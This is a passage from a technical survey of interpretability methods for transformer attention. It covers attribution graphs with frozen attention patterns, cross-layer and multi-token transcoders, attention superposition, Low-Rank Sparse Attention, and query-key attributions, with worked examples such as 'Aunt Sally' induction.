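Unlike most of the methods in the previous section, attribution graphs trace features all the way back to the prompt, but they hold the attention patterns constant. Ameisen and colleagues published the method in March 2025 and used it on two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial Claude 3.5 Haiku.

Ge et al. and Dunefsky et al. had already traced features with attention held constant in 2024. Ameisen et al. describe their own core logic as essentially that of Dunefsky et al., to which they added a new kind of transcoder, nodes for reconstruction errors, a different pruning method and an interactive viewer.

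### The cross-layer transcoder

An ordinary transcoder imitates one MLP layer, while a cross-layer transcoder imitates all of them together. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer but has a separate output direction for the MLP at that layer and at every later one. The imitation of the MLP output at layer $\ell$ is therefore a sum over features from that layer and all earlier ones:

$$\hat{y}^{(\ell)} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell} f^{(\ell')}$$

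Cross-layer transcoders shorten the graphs, because models often amplify the same information in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with ordinary transcoders contained a seven-step path of "Copenhagen" features activating one another. The cross-layer version replaced all of these with features in layer 1. But the original model may go through those steps, in which case the simpler graph misdescribes it.

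The largest dictionary for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an L0 of 88 and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, an L0 of 235 and a reconstruction error of 21.7%.

### The local replacement model

The simplest way to use a cross-layer transcoder is to run the model with the transcoder in place of the MLP layers. Each attention head still computes its own pattern. With the largest dictionary for the 18-layer model, this replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it included only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, explaining the original model requires a closer match.

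Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt:

1. They run the original model on the prompt and record its attention patterns, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. They substitute the transcoder for the MLP layers.
3. They replace the attention patterns and normalisation factors with the recorded values, which are now constants.
4. At every token and layer, they add the difference between the original MLP output and the transcoder's output. This error term is also a constant.

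The local model's activations and logits now match the original's exactly. This match doesn't measure the transcoder's quality, because the error term makes up any shortfall. For example, if the original MLP's output in some direction is 5 and the transcoder's is 4, the error term is 1 and the total is correct. If changing an earlier feature would raise the original output to 7 and the transcoder's to 5.5, the local model would give 6.5, because the error term stays at 1. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and diverges from it elsewhere.

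### Edges that add up

The only nonlinear step left is each feature's own activation function. This is a JumpReLU, which leaves a number unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise outputs zero. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, so the edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is

$$c_{s \to t} = f_s \sum_{\ell = \ell_s}^{\ell_t - 1} e_t^{\top} J_\ell\, d_s^{(\ell)}$$

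Here $d_s^{(\ell)}$ is the direction the source writes at layer $\ell$, and $J_\ell$ maps a vector from there to the target's token and layer. Apart from the normalisation factors, $J_\ell$ is a sum over every route between the two points. At each layer, a route either stays in the residual stream or passes through a head, which multiplies the vector by $A_{ij} W_{OV}$.

The edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation, the value that goes into the JumpReLU:

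$$f_t^{\text{pre}} = \sum_s c_{s \to t}$$

The sum runs over earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. In the invented example from the section on value paths, two heads connected a "Sally" feature to a "Sally comes next" feature. The induction head contributed 7.2 and the second head −1.0, so an attribution graph would combine them into one edge of 6.2. If other features add −0.3 and an error term adds 0.5, the target's pre-activation is exactly 6.4.

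Freezing attention patterns removes the problem of dividing credit between the factors of a product. Each source feature now multiplies only constants, so its contribution is well defined. Calculating it also takes little compute, because one backward pass from a target gives all of its incoming edges. The full graph needs one pass per target, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the share of behaviour explained by about 20%.

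### Three kinds of lost information

Like earlier circuits with frozen patterns, an attribution graph doesn't explain why a head attended where it did.

An attribution graph also doesn't show which heads carried the information, because each edge combines all the routes between two features. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this discards useful structure. For example, an induction head might regularly turn "X" features into "say X" features, while a successor head might turn "X" into "X+1".

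One attribution graph from March 2025 traced a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "petit" ("small"). It contained edges from "small" features to "large" features. The researchers who built it suspected that these edges came from attention heads that reverse a word's meaning, according to a later paper by much of the same team (Kamath and colleagues). They could not check this from the graph, or find out how such heads would detect that the prompt called for an opposite.

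Finally, the graph leaves out any effect a feature has by changing attention patterns, whether or not the feature also has a value path to the target.

The usual quality scores don't measure whether a graph explains attention patterns. Ameisen and colleagues calculate a completeness score, the share of incoming edges that come from features or tokens rather than error terms, with more weight on nodes that influence the output more. The score was 0.80 for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model continues with "telephone". Missing query-key effects don't appear as error terms, so a graph could score a perfect 1 without explaining attention at all.

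Freezing also ties each graph to one prompt, because many of its edges include attention weights from that prompt. Ameisen and colleagues calculate feature-to-feature weights that apply to every prompt, but these cover only the direct path through the residual stream and exclude attention.

### Prompts on which the graphs fail

The simplest failure is on the "Aunt Sally" prompt. The graph for Haiku shows only that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, which is obvious from the text. Ameisen and colleagues point out that earlier work on individual heads could explain the match between the two "Aunts", which the graph leaves out, so their result "might even be seen as a kind of regression".

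A reader can guess the missing part in the induction example, but this is harder in the second example, a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended. The options are (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865, and Haiku correctly answers "B". The graph traces this answer to a feature that is active on tokens following "(b)", with further paths from the token "B" and through a "say B" feature. This explains how the model produced the letter once it was attending to the second option, but not how it identified 1945 as the right year. Much the same graph could describe any multiple-choice question whose answer is B.

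The team investigated this case by hand. They found three features that seemed to be active on the correct option, and activating them on option C made the model answer "C". Freezing attention kept the answer from changing, which is good evidence that the model makes its choice through attention. They hypothesized that the "correct answer" features act as keys and that a feature for needing an answer acts as the query.

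However, *Circuit Tracing* distinguishes this hypothesis from what the experiments showed. The team didn't know which heads were involved, whether the "correct answer" features acted as keys, or whether the query feature existed. The model might instead label "B" and "1945" as belonging together and use that label to attend directly to "B". Kamath and colleagues returned to this prompt and "Aunt Sally" in July 2025 with a method that explains attention scores.

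The third case is less obvious because most of the graph looks informative. The 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each promote features for saying the word's first letter in the right position, and these promote "DAG". Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym that starts with N. But "National" has almost no influence on the output.

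Ameisen and colleagues suspect that "National" acts mainly by influencing attention. This is plausible, since the model doesn't need to produce another N but does need to work out that the next letter should come from "Digital". But "National" might also matter very little on this prompt, and the graph would look the same either way. An analyst could easily conclude that the word was unimportant, which makes this case more worrying than "Aunt Sally", where something is clearly missing.

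### The case for freezing

The main argument for freezing attention is that it separates what the heads moved from why they attended where they did. Elhage and colleagues' two-step analysis of 2021 was based on the same argument. Ameisen and colleagues argue that dividing credit in a nonlinear system is difficult even with the best available methods, so it is better to have one part they can analyse exactly and another they know is unfinished.

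They also ask where the difficulty went. Some of it became paths with several steps, which an analyst can follow. Some went into the frozen attention patterns and normalisation factors, where it is at least a known gap. The rest may be hidden in the transcoder, if it learned a shortcut that produces the right output by a different method from the original MLP layers. They consider only this last possibility clearly bad.

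Comparing frozen edges with the mixed edges in *Sparse Feature Circuits* supports their argument, since a frozen edge covers less but is easier to interpret. But the separation is a complete strategy only if someone also answers the second question. Elhage and colleagues answered it for their small models, while Ameisen and colleagues say they do not attempt to.

Freezing attention patterns leaves little of interest unexplained when attention does something routine. To calculate 36+59, Haiku has to bring information about both numbers to the "=" token, but how it combines them there is more interesting. The graph contains one path for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. When the team suppressed the features for a final 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95. The last digit was wrong but the size was still about right, as expected if separate paths compute them.

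Factual questions with an intermediate step can also work well. For "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", "Dallas" leads to "Texas" and then to "Austin" in a graph of Haiku. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, found similar "Texas" features in the open model Gemma-2 2B. When they suppressed these features and strongly activated "California" features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%. The frozen graph includes the steps from city to state to capital, which are what an analyst would most want to explain here.

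These successes don't show how often freezing is harmless. Ameisen and colleagues say that they focused on cases where attention wasn't the crux, and that they also found many cases where the limitation made their graphs "essentially useless". They don't estimate how common either kind of case is.

### Testing the graphs on the original model

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, so its predictions about the original model need testing. The usual test is to change a feature in the original model and see whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts.

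An intervention can reveal effects through attention only if the attention patterns can change. One could run each intervention twice, once with the recorded patterns and once with the heads recomputing them. If the results differed, the feature would also be acting through attention. In the "Sally" example, removing "previous token was Aunt" would leave the target feature active in the first run but switch it off in the second. The locked answer on the World War II question is similar evidence.

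In most of their interventions, however, Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention fixed in the original model. They point out that this almost guarantees agreement between the graph and the experiment on direct edges, because both use the same attention weights and the path from one feature to the next is linear in both. The experiments therefore mainly test what happens after the first step. If feature A excites B, and B excites C, suppressing A will almost automatically reduce B, so the experiment mainly tests whether C also falls. These experiments couldn't have confirmed the team's suspicion about "National", because keeping attention fixed prevented the suspected effect.

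The tests were lenient in other ways too. The team usually changed several related features at once, set them to negative values instead of zero, and chose the range of layers where the intervention had the largest effect.

The researchers also tested the 18-layer model more systematically. Over 20 prompts, they removed features one at a time and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence calculated from the graphs. The graphs were therefore a good guide to which features affected which others over short distances, at least with attention fixed.

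The broadest test applied the same change to the local replacement model and the original model, then compared the effects on the residual stream. One layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 means identical directions) and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. At that similarity, even a perfectly scaled prediction would have an error of 0.36, so the predicted size was probably about right at that layer. Over later layers, the directions gradually diverged and the sizes became badly wrong, especially with larger dictionaries.

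The team froze the attention patterns in both models for this test, so frozen attention can't explain the divergence between them. For the same reason, the test can't measure how much freezing reduces accuracy. Measuring that would require repeating the comparison with attention free to change in the original model, and the two models would probably agree less.

Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the errors in size come from the frozen normalisation factors. The original model rescales the residual stream after a change, while the local model keeps the old scale. The constant error terms could also contribute, as in the example where the local model gave 6.5 and the original 7. The transcoder may also work differently from the MLP layers it imitates. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares this to sorting algorithms, which can produce the same sorted list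 by different steps. A transcoder with this problem could match the original on ordinary text but respond differently to an intervention.

Letting attention change makes interventions more realistic but also harder to interpret. When Kamath and colleagues later tried to stop Haiku from completing "Aunt Sally" by changing what heads attended to, they had to alter roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, altering fewer than half as many was enough. They suspect that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so. Freezing attention prevents this compensation, so it can make a few heads look more important than they are in normal use.

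### Open-source tools

Several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs for open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits. The circuit-tracer library by Hanna and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the original method, supports versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with up to 14 billion parameters. It still freezes attention patterns and normalisation factors when it calculates edges. Hanna and colleagues warn that the resulting circuits often miss features that matter for attention, and in November 2025 they listed attention-pattern tracing among the planned additions. *Attribution graphs and circuit tracing for language model interpretability*, a third-party package of the library, also describes graphs containing only transcoder features, error terms, input tokens and output logits.

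Neuronpedia now also offers graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that use sparse replacements, developed by the research group OpenMOSS, for both the attention and MLP layers. These graphs have separate nodes for attention, and selecting one shows the query and key features that contribute most to where it attends.

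## Replacing attention heads with sparse components, 2023 to 2026

OpenMOSS's graphs for Qwen3-1.7B replace the attention heads as well as the MLP layers, because a head may be the wrong unit to explain. Under attention superposition, several heads share one behaviour, and each also contributes to others. Splitting one head's attention score into feature pairs then explains the score accurately but may misrepresent the behaviour, because some of the pairs belong to other behaviours and part of this one happens in heads the analyst hasn't examined.

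The survey of head roles in GPT-2 Small provided little evidence about whether a single role can span several heads. Researchers looked for such roles first in toy models, and then in real models by training replacements for their attention layers.

### Skip-trigrams in a one-layer model

Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan described the idea in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They trained one-layer transformers on random tokens in which certain skip-trigrams were unusually common. A skip-trigram, written A … B → C, is a rule that predicts C if the current token is B and A appeared earlier.

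They concentrated on rules that share their first token, such as 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, and called them "OV-incoherent". One head can't follow both rules by attending to the 0, because its OV circuit reads only the attended token and so raises the same logits whether the current token is 1 or 2.

Several heads can get around this by attending to the 0 in different proportions. Suppose there is a third rule, 0 … 3 → 6, and only two heads. When each head gives the 0 all its attention, head A adds 4 to the logit for "4" and 3 to the logit for "6", while head B adds 4 to the logit for "5" and 3 to the logit for "6" (these numbers are invented).

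| Current token | Head A's attention to 0 | Head B's attention to 0 | Logit for "4" | Logit for "5" | Logit for "6" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | **4** | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | **4** | 3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | **3** |

The two heads together get all three rules right. But after token 3, head A adds 2 to the logit for "4" and only 1.5 to the logit for "6", so an analyst who studied only head A would conclude that it predicts the wrong token.

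When the training data contained more incompatible rules than the model had heads, the trained models spread each rule across at least two heads. Jermyn, Olah and Henighan took this as a reason to be cautious about studying heads in isolation.

### A solution without superposition

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah partly withdrew this interpretation in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023). They had found that two heads can follow a large number of OV-incoherent rules with zero loss:

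1. The first head always attends to the current token and raises the logit that would be correct if 0 had appeared earlier. At token 1, it raises the logit for "4".
2. The second head attends to the 0 if there is one, and then adds nothing. If there is no 0, it attends to the current token and cancels the first head's output.

Having more rules than heads doesn't force a model to use superposition, and the team was no longer certain that "attention head superposition" best described their example. However, the trained models didn't divide the two jobs neatly, and each head took a subset of the rules.

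The two-head solution still supports the warning about single heads, since the first head appears to predict "4" after every 1. A circuit with frozen attention patterns also misses part of this solution. On a text that contains both 0 and 1, the value path to "4" starts at the 1 and runs through the first head. The 0 matters only because it draws the second head's attention away from the 1, so the frozen circuit has no edge from the 0.

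### Five attention features in two heads

Jermyn, Olah and Conerly built a different toy model for Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), published in January. They generated five "true" attention features, each with its own sparse attention pattern $A_k$ and sparse OV matrix $V_k$. The model had to squeeze all five into two heads using a learned mixing matrix, which gave each feature $k$ a pair of numbers $m_k$, one for each head. The same numbers mixed the patterns and the OV matrices. Before a final ReLU, the two heads together produce

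$$\sum_{k=1}^{5} \sum_{l=1}^{5} (m_k \cdot m_l)\; A_k\, X\, V_l$$

where $X$ holds the residual stream at every token. The terms with $k = l$ are the ones the model should produce. In the others, one feature's pattern moves another feature's information, which is interference. Five vectors in two dimensions can't all be perpendicular, so representing all five features makes some interference unavoidable.

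After training, the mixing vectors formed a geometric arrangement much like the one ordinary features form when they share too few dimensions. The team found that sparse OV matrices were important for this, and usually saw no superposition when the matrices were dense. That makes sense, because sparse matrices keep most interference terms close to zero.

This is a cleaner example of superposition than the skip-trigrams, but it leaves out the QK circuit. The model received the five patterns ready-made and only had to mix them, whereas a real head computes its pattern from queries and keys through a softmax.

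### The attention replacement layer

If a real layer packs many attention features into a few heads, training a layer with many more heads to imitate it might separate the features. The January 2024 notes mention early work on such a wide attention block, and Jermyn and colleagues reported the results in 2025.

Their attention replacement layer receives the same inputs as the original and learns to reproduce its outputs. Each replacement head should correspond to one attention feature, so training penalises heads with complicated QK and OV circuits. The team tried many penalties and preferred this one:

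$$\left( \|W_{QK}\|_* \; \|W_{OV}\|_* \right)^{\beta}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2} < \beta < 1$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values. The limits on $\beta$ make the penalty separate unrelated behaviours while keeping induction in one piece. Take $\beta = 0.75$ and give every direction a strength of 1:

- Four independent skip-trigrams in one head make both norms 4, so the penalty is $16^{0.75} = 8$. Four separate heads cost 1 each, or 4 in total, so the penalty favours splitting them.
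- Suppose an induction head can match any of four words and move any of four kinds of information. Its penalty is also 8. Splitting it into simple heads would take one for every combination of a match and a kind of information, at a total cost of 16, so the penalty favours keeping one head.

With $\beta$ below ½, the penalty would favour merging the skip-trigrams, and with $\beta$ above 1, it would favour splitting the induction head.

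The team found replacement heads for specific skip-trigrams and others that seemed to perform induction, but the results were always messy. They mainly suspected poor optimisation. Scaling to large numbers of heads was hard to engineer, there were many settings and loss functions to choose from, and the team had no clear measure of which version was better. They still thought the approach could probably work, though not easily, and moved on to simpler experiments.

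### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder avoids learning new attention patterns by reusing those of the original layer. It has three parts:

1. An encoder reads the residual stream at each source token and calculates feature activations, as in an SAE.
2. Each feature has its own learned mixture of the original heads' patterns, which moves its activation from the source tokens to later ones.
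3. A decoder turns the activations that arrive at each token into a prediction of the layer's output.

Apart from biases, the activation of feature $n$ that arrives at token $i$, and the predicted output there, are

$$z_{n,i} = \sum_{j \le i} \Big( \sum_h \lambda_{n,h}\, A^{(h)}_{ij} \Big) f_n(x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_n z_{n,i}\, d_n$$

The numbers $\lambda_{n,h}$ make up the feature's head loading vector. Suppose a "Sally" feature has loadings of 0.8 and 0.5 on two heads, which attend from the second "Aunt" to "Sally" with weights of 0.9 and 0.4. The combined weight is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.92, so an activation of 4 at "Sally" contributes 3.68 at the second "Aunt". Loadings can be negative, and the mixture can include an extra "head" that always attends to the current token, which lets the transcoder imitate MLP computation too.

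Jermyn and colleagues trained versions with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model. Many features had readable attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising items, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. The induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and many had nearly identical loadings. Features with similar loadings often had related functions, such as tracking the position within a clause. A common but unexplained type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the one before.

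To test for superposition, the team trained a second version that limited each feature to one head. At the same error, this version usually needed two to four times as many active features. Its features also looked worse, with more attention between seemingly unrelated tokens.

The increase in L0 is roughly what one would expect if a typical behaviour spanned a few heads, since the restricted version would need a separate feature for each. But the increase could also occur without superposition. If two heads did only induction, in slightly different ways, a mixture of the two could still beat either one alone. Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition, which seems about right.

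### What moves and where it goes

Multi-token transcoders also let the team test whether the information that heads move depends on where they move it. If it doesn't, residual-stream SAE features should work as well as features whose training took movement into account. The value-path methods of 2024 relied on a similar assumption, since they traced existing features through the heads.

The team compared multi-token features with SAE features sent through whichever head moved them most on a given text. The multi-token features looked somewhat cleaner, "but not hugely so". In a second test, the team trained an encoder only to reconstruct the residual stream, and a separate decoder to move the encoder's features through one head each. These features were much harder to interpret than those of the ordinary single-head transcoder. Their reconstructions were somewhat better when very few features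 were active, and otherwise about the same or substantially worse.

Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the two sides of attention are probably linked and that researchers should study them together. This suggests that the features in value-path traces may not be the simplest units for describing what attention does, though it doesn't make the traces wrong.

They had also expected attention behaviours to be either skip-trigrams, which move one direction, or copying behaviours like induction, which move many. Each multi-token feature moves only one direction, so a copying behaviour should appear as a large cluster of features with similar head loadings. Cluster sizes instead varied smoothly from small to large, so there may be many intermediate cases.

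### Sharing across layers

Behaviours could also span heads in different layers. Jermyn and colleagues tested this with attention value SAEs, which reconstruct the combined value vectors of several heads. They chose layers 4 and 10 because these contained the clearest induction heads, then trained one SAE on each layer and one on both together. At the same error, the joint SAE needed about half as many active features as the two separate ones combined.

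They considered this significant evidence that attention representations cross layers, but it is weaker evidence that attention behaviours do. A value vector describes what a head would move from a token, whether or not any later token attends there. If a "Sally" feature stays in the residual stream from layer 4 to layer 10, it can appear in the values of both layers, and a joint dictionary can represent it once. Sharing features this way could make the dictionary much smaller even if the heads in the two layers attended for unrelated reasons.

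None of these experiments explains attention patterns. Value SAEs don't involve the patterns, and multi-token transcoders take them from the original heads. A mixture such as "0.8 of one head and 0.5 of another" shows which heads to investigate, but the analyst still has to explain two attention scores and decide which of their feature pairs belong to the behaviour. The team tried to explain patterns with QK diagonalization.

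### Low-Rank Sparse Attention

A month after the first attribution graphs, the OpenMOSS group published a working version of the wide replacement layer. *Low-Rank Sparse Attention*, or Lorsa, which *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* introduced, replaces a layer's heads with thousands of small units that calculate their own attention patterns. Each unit reads one direction at the source tokens and writes one direction at the destination:

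$$z_{n,i} = \sum_{j \le i} A^{(g)}_{ij}\, (w_v^n \cdot x_j), \qquad \hat{y}_i = \sum_{n\, \in\, \text{top } K} z_{n,i}\, w_o^n$$

Here $A^{(g)}$ is the attention pattern of the group that unit $n$ belongs to. At each token, only the $K$ units with the largest activations contribute to the output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa units per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
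| Separate attention patterns per layer | 96 | 256 |
| Active units per token | 64 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each unit would have its own simple QK circuit, but reconstruction got much worse when the researchers gave queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads. They therefore kept the full number of dimensions and saved parameters by having 64 units share each attention pattern in Pythia and 128 in Llama. This fits evidence from other methods that matching words takes many dimensions.

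Lorsa learns new attention patterns to some extent. Fixing the query and key weights to those of the original heads left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.2% when training could adjust them. With fixed weights, each unit must use the pattern of one original head, much as in Jermyn and colleagues' single-head test. The rise in error of about a tenth isn't directly comparable to the two- to fourfold rise in L0, because the first was measured at a fixed number of active units and the second at a fixed error. If extra units reduce the error only slowly, both could reflect a similar disadvantage.

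### What the Lorsa units do

One unit in Pythia-160M performs induction for "you". It reads features for "you" and "your" at the source token and promotes "you" as the next word. To find out why it attends there, researchers removed SAE features from the query and key sides separately and measured how much the attention pattern changed. The main query features indicated that the current token was a word like "with", "thank" or "do". The main key features indicated that a token was "you" and that one of these words came before it.

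This is the usual induction match, but the unit's output comes almost equally from two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7. In a broader test of induction, head 5.0 contributed more than six times as much as head 5.7, so someone tracing this behaviour might have studied only head 5.0 and missed about half of it. With Lorsa, the analyst has a single QK circuit to explain. However, the researchers measured the influence of query and key features separately, so they didn't test individual pairs.

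They also counted how many original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit's output. About half of the units in Pythia-160M needed only one head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the remaining eighth needed more. By this count, about half of the units span several heads, but the paper's main text gives about 25%, so the exact share is unclear. Even 25% would make attention superposition fairly common.

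In Llama-3.1-8B, some units specialise in arithmetic. For "36+62=", three units bring information about the first number to the equals sign. One is active for numbers from 27 to 43, one for last digits from 4 to 6, and one for last digits from 6 to 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions. Three other units identify 62 in a similar way. An ordinary head's attention pattern would show that the head attended to "36", but not that the model retrieved the number as a combination of overlapping ranges for its value and last digit.

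Other units attend from all later tokens in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency. The 2026 conference version of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* added units that perform induction on characters within tokens.

To compare interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o describe each unit and then use the description to predict where the unit would be active or which tokens it would draw on. Across 24 comparisons with attention-output SAEs in Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in six and lower in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa's units are therefore about as easy to describe as SAE features, and their activations also have an attention pattern that an analyst can try to explain.

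### Costs and limits of Lorsa

The Lorsa layers in the table have eight times as many parameters as the layers they replace, and most of their units are inactive despite a search for better settings. Attention-output SAEs had the same problem. Lorsa's error is also generally higher than that of an SAE on the same layer, though the comparison somewhat favors the SAE, which receives the output it has to reproduce, while Lorsa must predict that output from the layer's input. The two methods tend to fail on the same tokens, so something in attention outputs may be hard for sparse dictionaries in general.

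Sharing attention patterns makes individual units harder to explain. Some groups that share a pattern contain related units, but others have no obvious connection, so the QK circuit may serve several functions at once. OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, the documentation for the group's software, gives example settings for Qwen3-1.7B in which 65,536 units share 16 patterns, or 4,096 units per pattern. This is no more patterns than the original layer has heads. The documentation also recommends starting training from the original query and key weights. A Lorsa layer trained this way may do more to separate the information the heads move than to separate what determines where they attend.

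Each Lorsa layer also replaces a single layer, so it can't represent a behaviour that spans several layers. The researchers looked for units that influence later units' queries or keys, but their early attempts failed, except for induction in the two-layer model mentioned earlier.

By contrast, *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) trains a separate encoder for the output of each head in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A single decoder covers the whole layer, and each feature belongs to exactly one head. This makes it easier to find the heads behind a behaviour, but if three heads share a behaviour, describing it will probably take at least three features.

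### Complete replacement models

In February 2026 OpenMOSS combined Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models, according to the page for its software package, *Llamascopium*. These models are complete in the sense that every attention and MLP layer has a sparse replacement, but both Lorsa and transcoders leave errors.

In graphs from these models, a transcoder feature at one token can activate a Lorsa unit at a later token, which then activates transcoder features there. Each attention step is a separate node with one attention pattern, unlike in an ordinary attribution graph, so the analyst knows which attention score to expand.

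*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes how Neuronpedia displays this expansion. Neuronpedia lists the individual query and key features, and also the feature pairs that contribute most to a unit's attention from one token to another. Listing the pairs avoids counting each match twice.

These graphs explain the attention of the Lorsa units, not of the original heads. If two original heads attend to the same token for different reasons, a unit that reproduces their combined output may have learned one of those reasons, both, or a third that works equally well on the training text. Good reconstruction alone doesn't show which it learned, so testing this would require changing the supposed query or key features in the original model and checking whether its heads stop attending to that token.

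### Training models to attend sparsely

Another option is to simplify the model's own attention. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) further trains GPT-2 to make its attention patterns sparse, so most connections between tokens have no effect. The researchers then train cross-layer transcoders on the sparse and original models and build attribution graphs for each.

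They calculated how much each head, and each pair of query and key tokens within a head, contributed to every edge in these graphs. To account for 90% of an edge, the sparse model needed on average 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the original. In one case, it needed five heads, compared with more than forty in the original.

This makes it much easier to find the heads behind an edge and leaves far fewer attention scores to explain, but it doesn't explain those scores, each of which is still a sum over feature pairs. The circuits also belong to the retrained model. Even if that model predicts text as well as the original GPT-2, it may attend for different reasons, so its circuits are only indirect evidence about the original.

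OpenAI went further and trained a transformer on Python code with most of its weights set to zero. Sparse query and key weights should leave fewer ways for two tokens to match, which could simplify the attention scores. Neuronpedia's viewer for this model covers only the MLP layers so far, and Lin and colleagues warn that the release is not yet fully validated.

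## Adding query-key explanations to attribution graphs, from July 2025

Four months after the first attribution graphs, Kamath and colleagues at Anthropic added a way to explain where attention heads attend. Unlike Lorsa, their method keeps the model's own heads. It still uses recorded attention patterns to calculate edges, but an analyst can look up which heads carried an edge and which features led those heads to attend where they did. The team tried it on Claude 3.5 Haiku with a range of prompts, including several on which the March 2025 graphs had failed.

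### QK attributions and head loadings

QK attributions expand an attention score into pairs of features, biases and error terms, sorted by size. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that others had used the same strategy in less depth. They call Ge and colleagues' transcoder circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) the closest work, and also mention Wynroe and Sharkey's learned mask and the score analysis by Kissane and colleagues. Kamath and colleagues mainly add a systematic way to choose which heads to explain.

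They do this with head loadings, which divide an edge among the heads that carried it. For a source feature $s$ at token $j$ and a target feature $t$ at token $i$ in the next layer, the loading of head $h$ is

$$f_s\, f_t\, A^{(h)}_{ij} \left( d_t^{\top} W_{OV}^{(h)}\, d_s \right)$$

This is nearly the value-path formula from 2024. It uses the target's decoder direction instead of its encoder row, because the features come from SAEs and the team treats an SAE's encoder only as a tool for finding which features are active. It also multiplies by the target's activation.

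Suppose a "Sally" feature has an activation of 4 at the first "Sally", and a "say Sally" feature has an activation of 2 at the second "Aunt". (The numbers are invented.)

| Head | Attention to "Sally" | OV weight | Loading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.6 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

Head A carries 86% of the edge, so an analyst would look at its QK attributions first. Head C attends to "Sally" almost as strongly but moves no information that affects this target, so the analyst doesn't need to explain its attention here.

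### A dictionary at every layer

Head loadings are easy to calculate only if each edge crosses a single attention layer, because the number of routes through the heads multiplies with every additional layer. Kamath and colleagues therefore train an SAE on the residual stream at every layer and draw edges only between features in adjacent layers. Several heads can still contribute to the same edge, but each route along it passes through at most one head.

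They also tried multi-token transcoders and attention-output SAEs, which shorten the paths in the same way. Both approximate what each layer adds to the residual stream, so their errors accumulated across layers and error nodes dominated the attributions. By contrast, an SAE on the residual stream reconstructs the whole stream at each layer.

The drawback is that the MLP layers are nonlinear again. An edge between adjacent layers now runs through the attention heads, the residual connection and the original MLP. Kamath and colleagues estimate attributions with gradients, which describe the MLP only near its recorded activations. Suppose a neuron switches on when its input exceeds 3, and two features each contribute 2. If both are active, the neuron is on and each feature gets credit for its 2. If only one is active, the neuron is off and that feature gets no credit, even though its activation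 and the weights haven't changed. They warn that attributions through MLPs may be hard to interpret or may apply only to the prompt being studied.

### Both steps of induction

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, a small set of heads carries the edges from "Sally" features at the first "Sally" to "say Sally" features at the second "Aunt". The QK attributions suggest that these heads combine two searches, one for any name and one for the names of aunts and uncles. This is looser than the textbook account, in which a head matches two occurrences of the same word.

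To test this, Kamath and colleagues chose heads with high loadings and scaled the "name of aunt/uncle" features at "Sally" only in those heads' key inputs, leaving the value paths intact. Removing the features from the keys stopped the induction completely, and Haiku predicted generic names for aunts instead. This is good evidence that the features help attract attention to "Sally", but weaker evidence for any particular query-key feature pair, because the change affects every query feature that interacts with these keys.

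The experiment required steering roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads, but fewer than half as many when Kamath and colleagues froze the other heads' patterns. They suspect a "hydra head" effect, in which later heads compensate, much like the backup name movers in IOI. If so, head loadings can't identify all the heads that matter, because the loadings come from an ordinary run of the model, and a backup head may carry very little until the main heads fail. The team left a closer study to future work.

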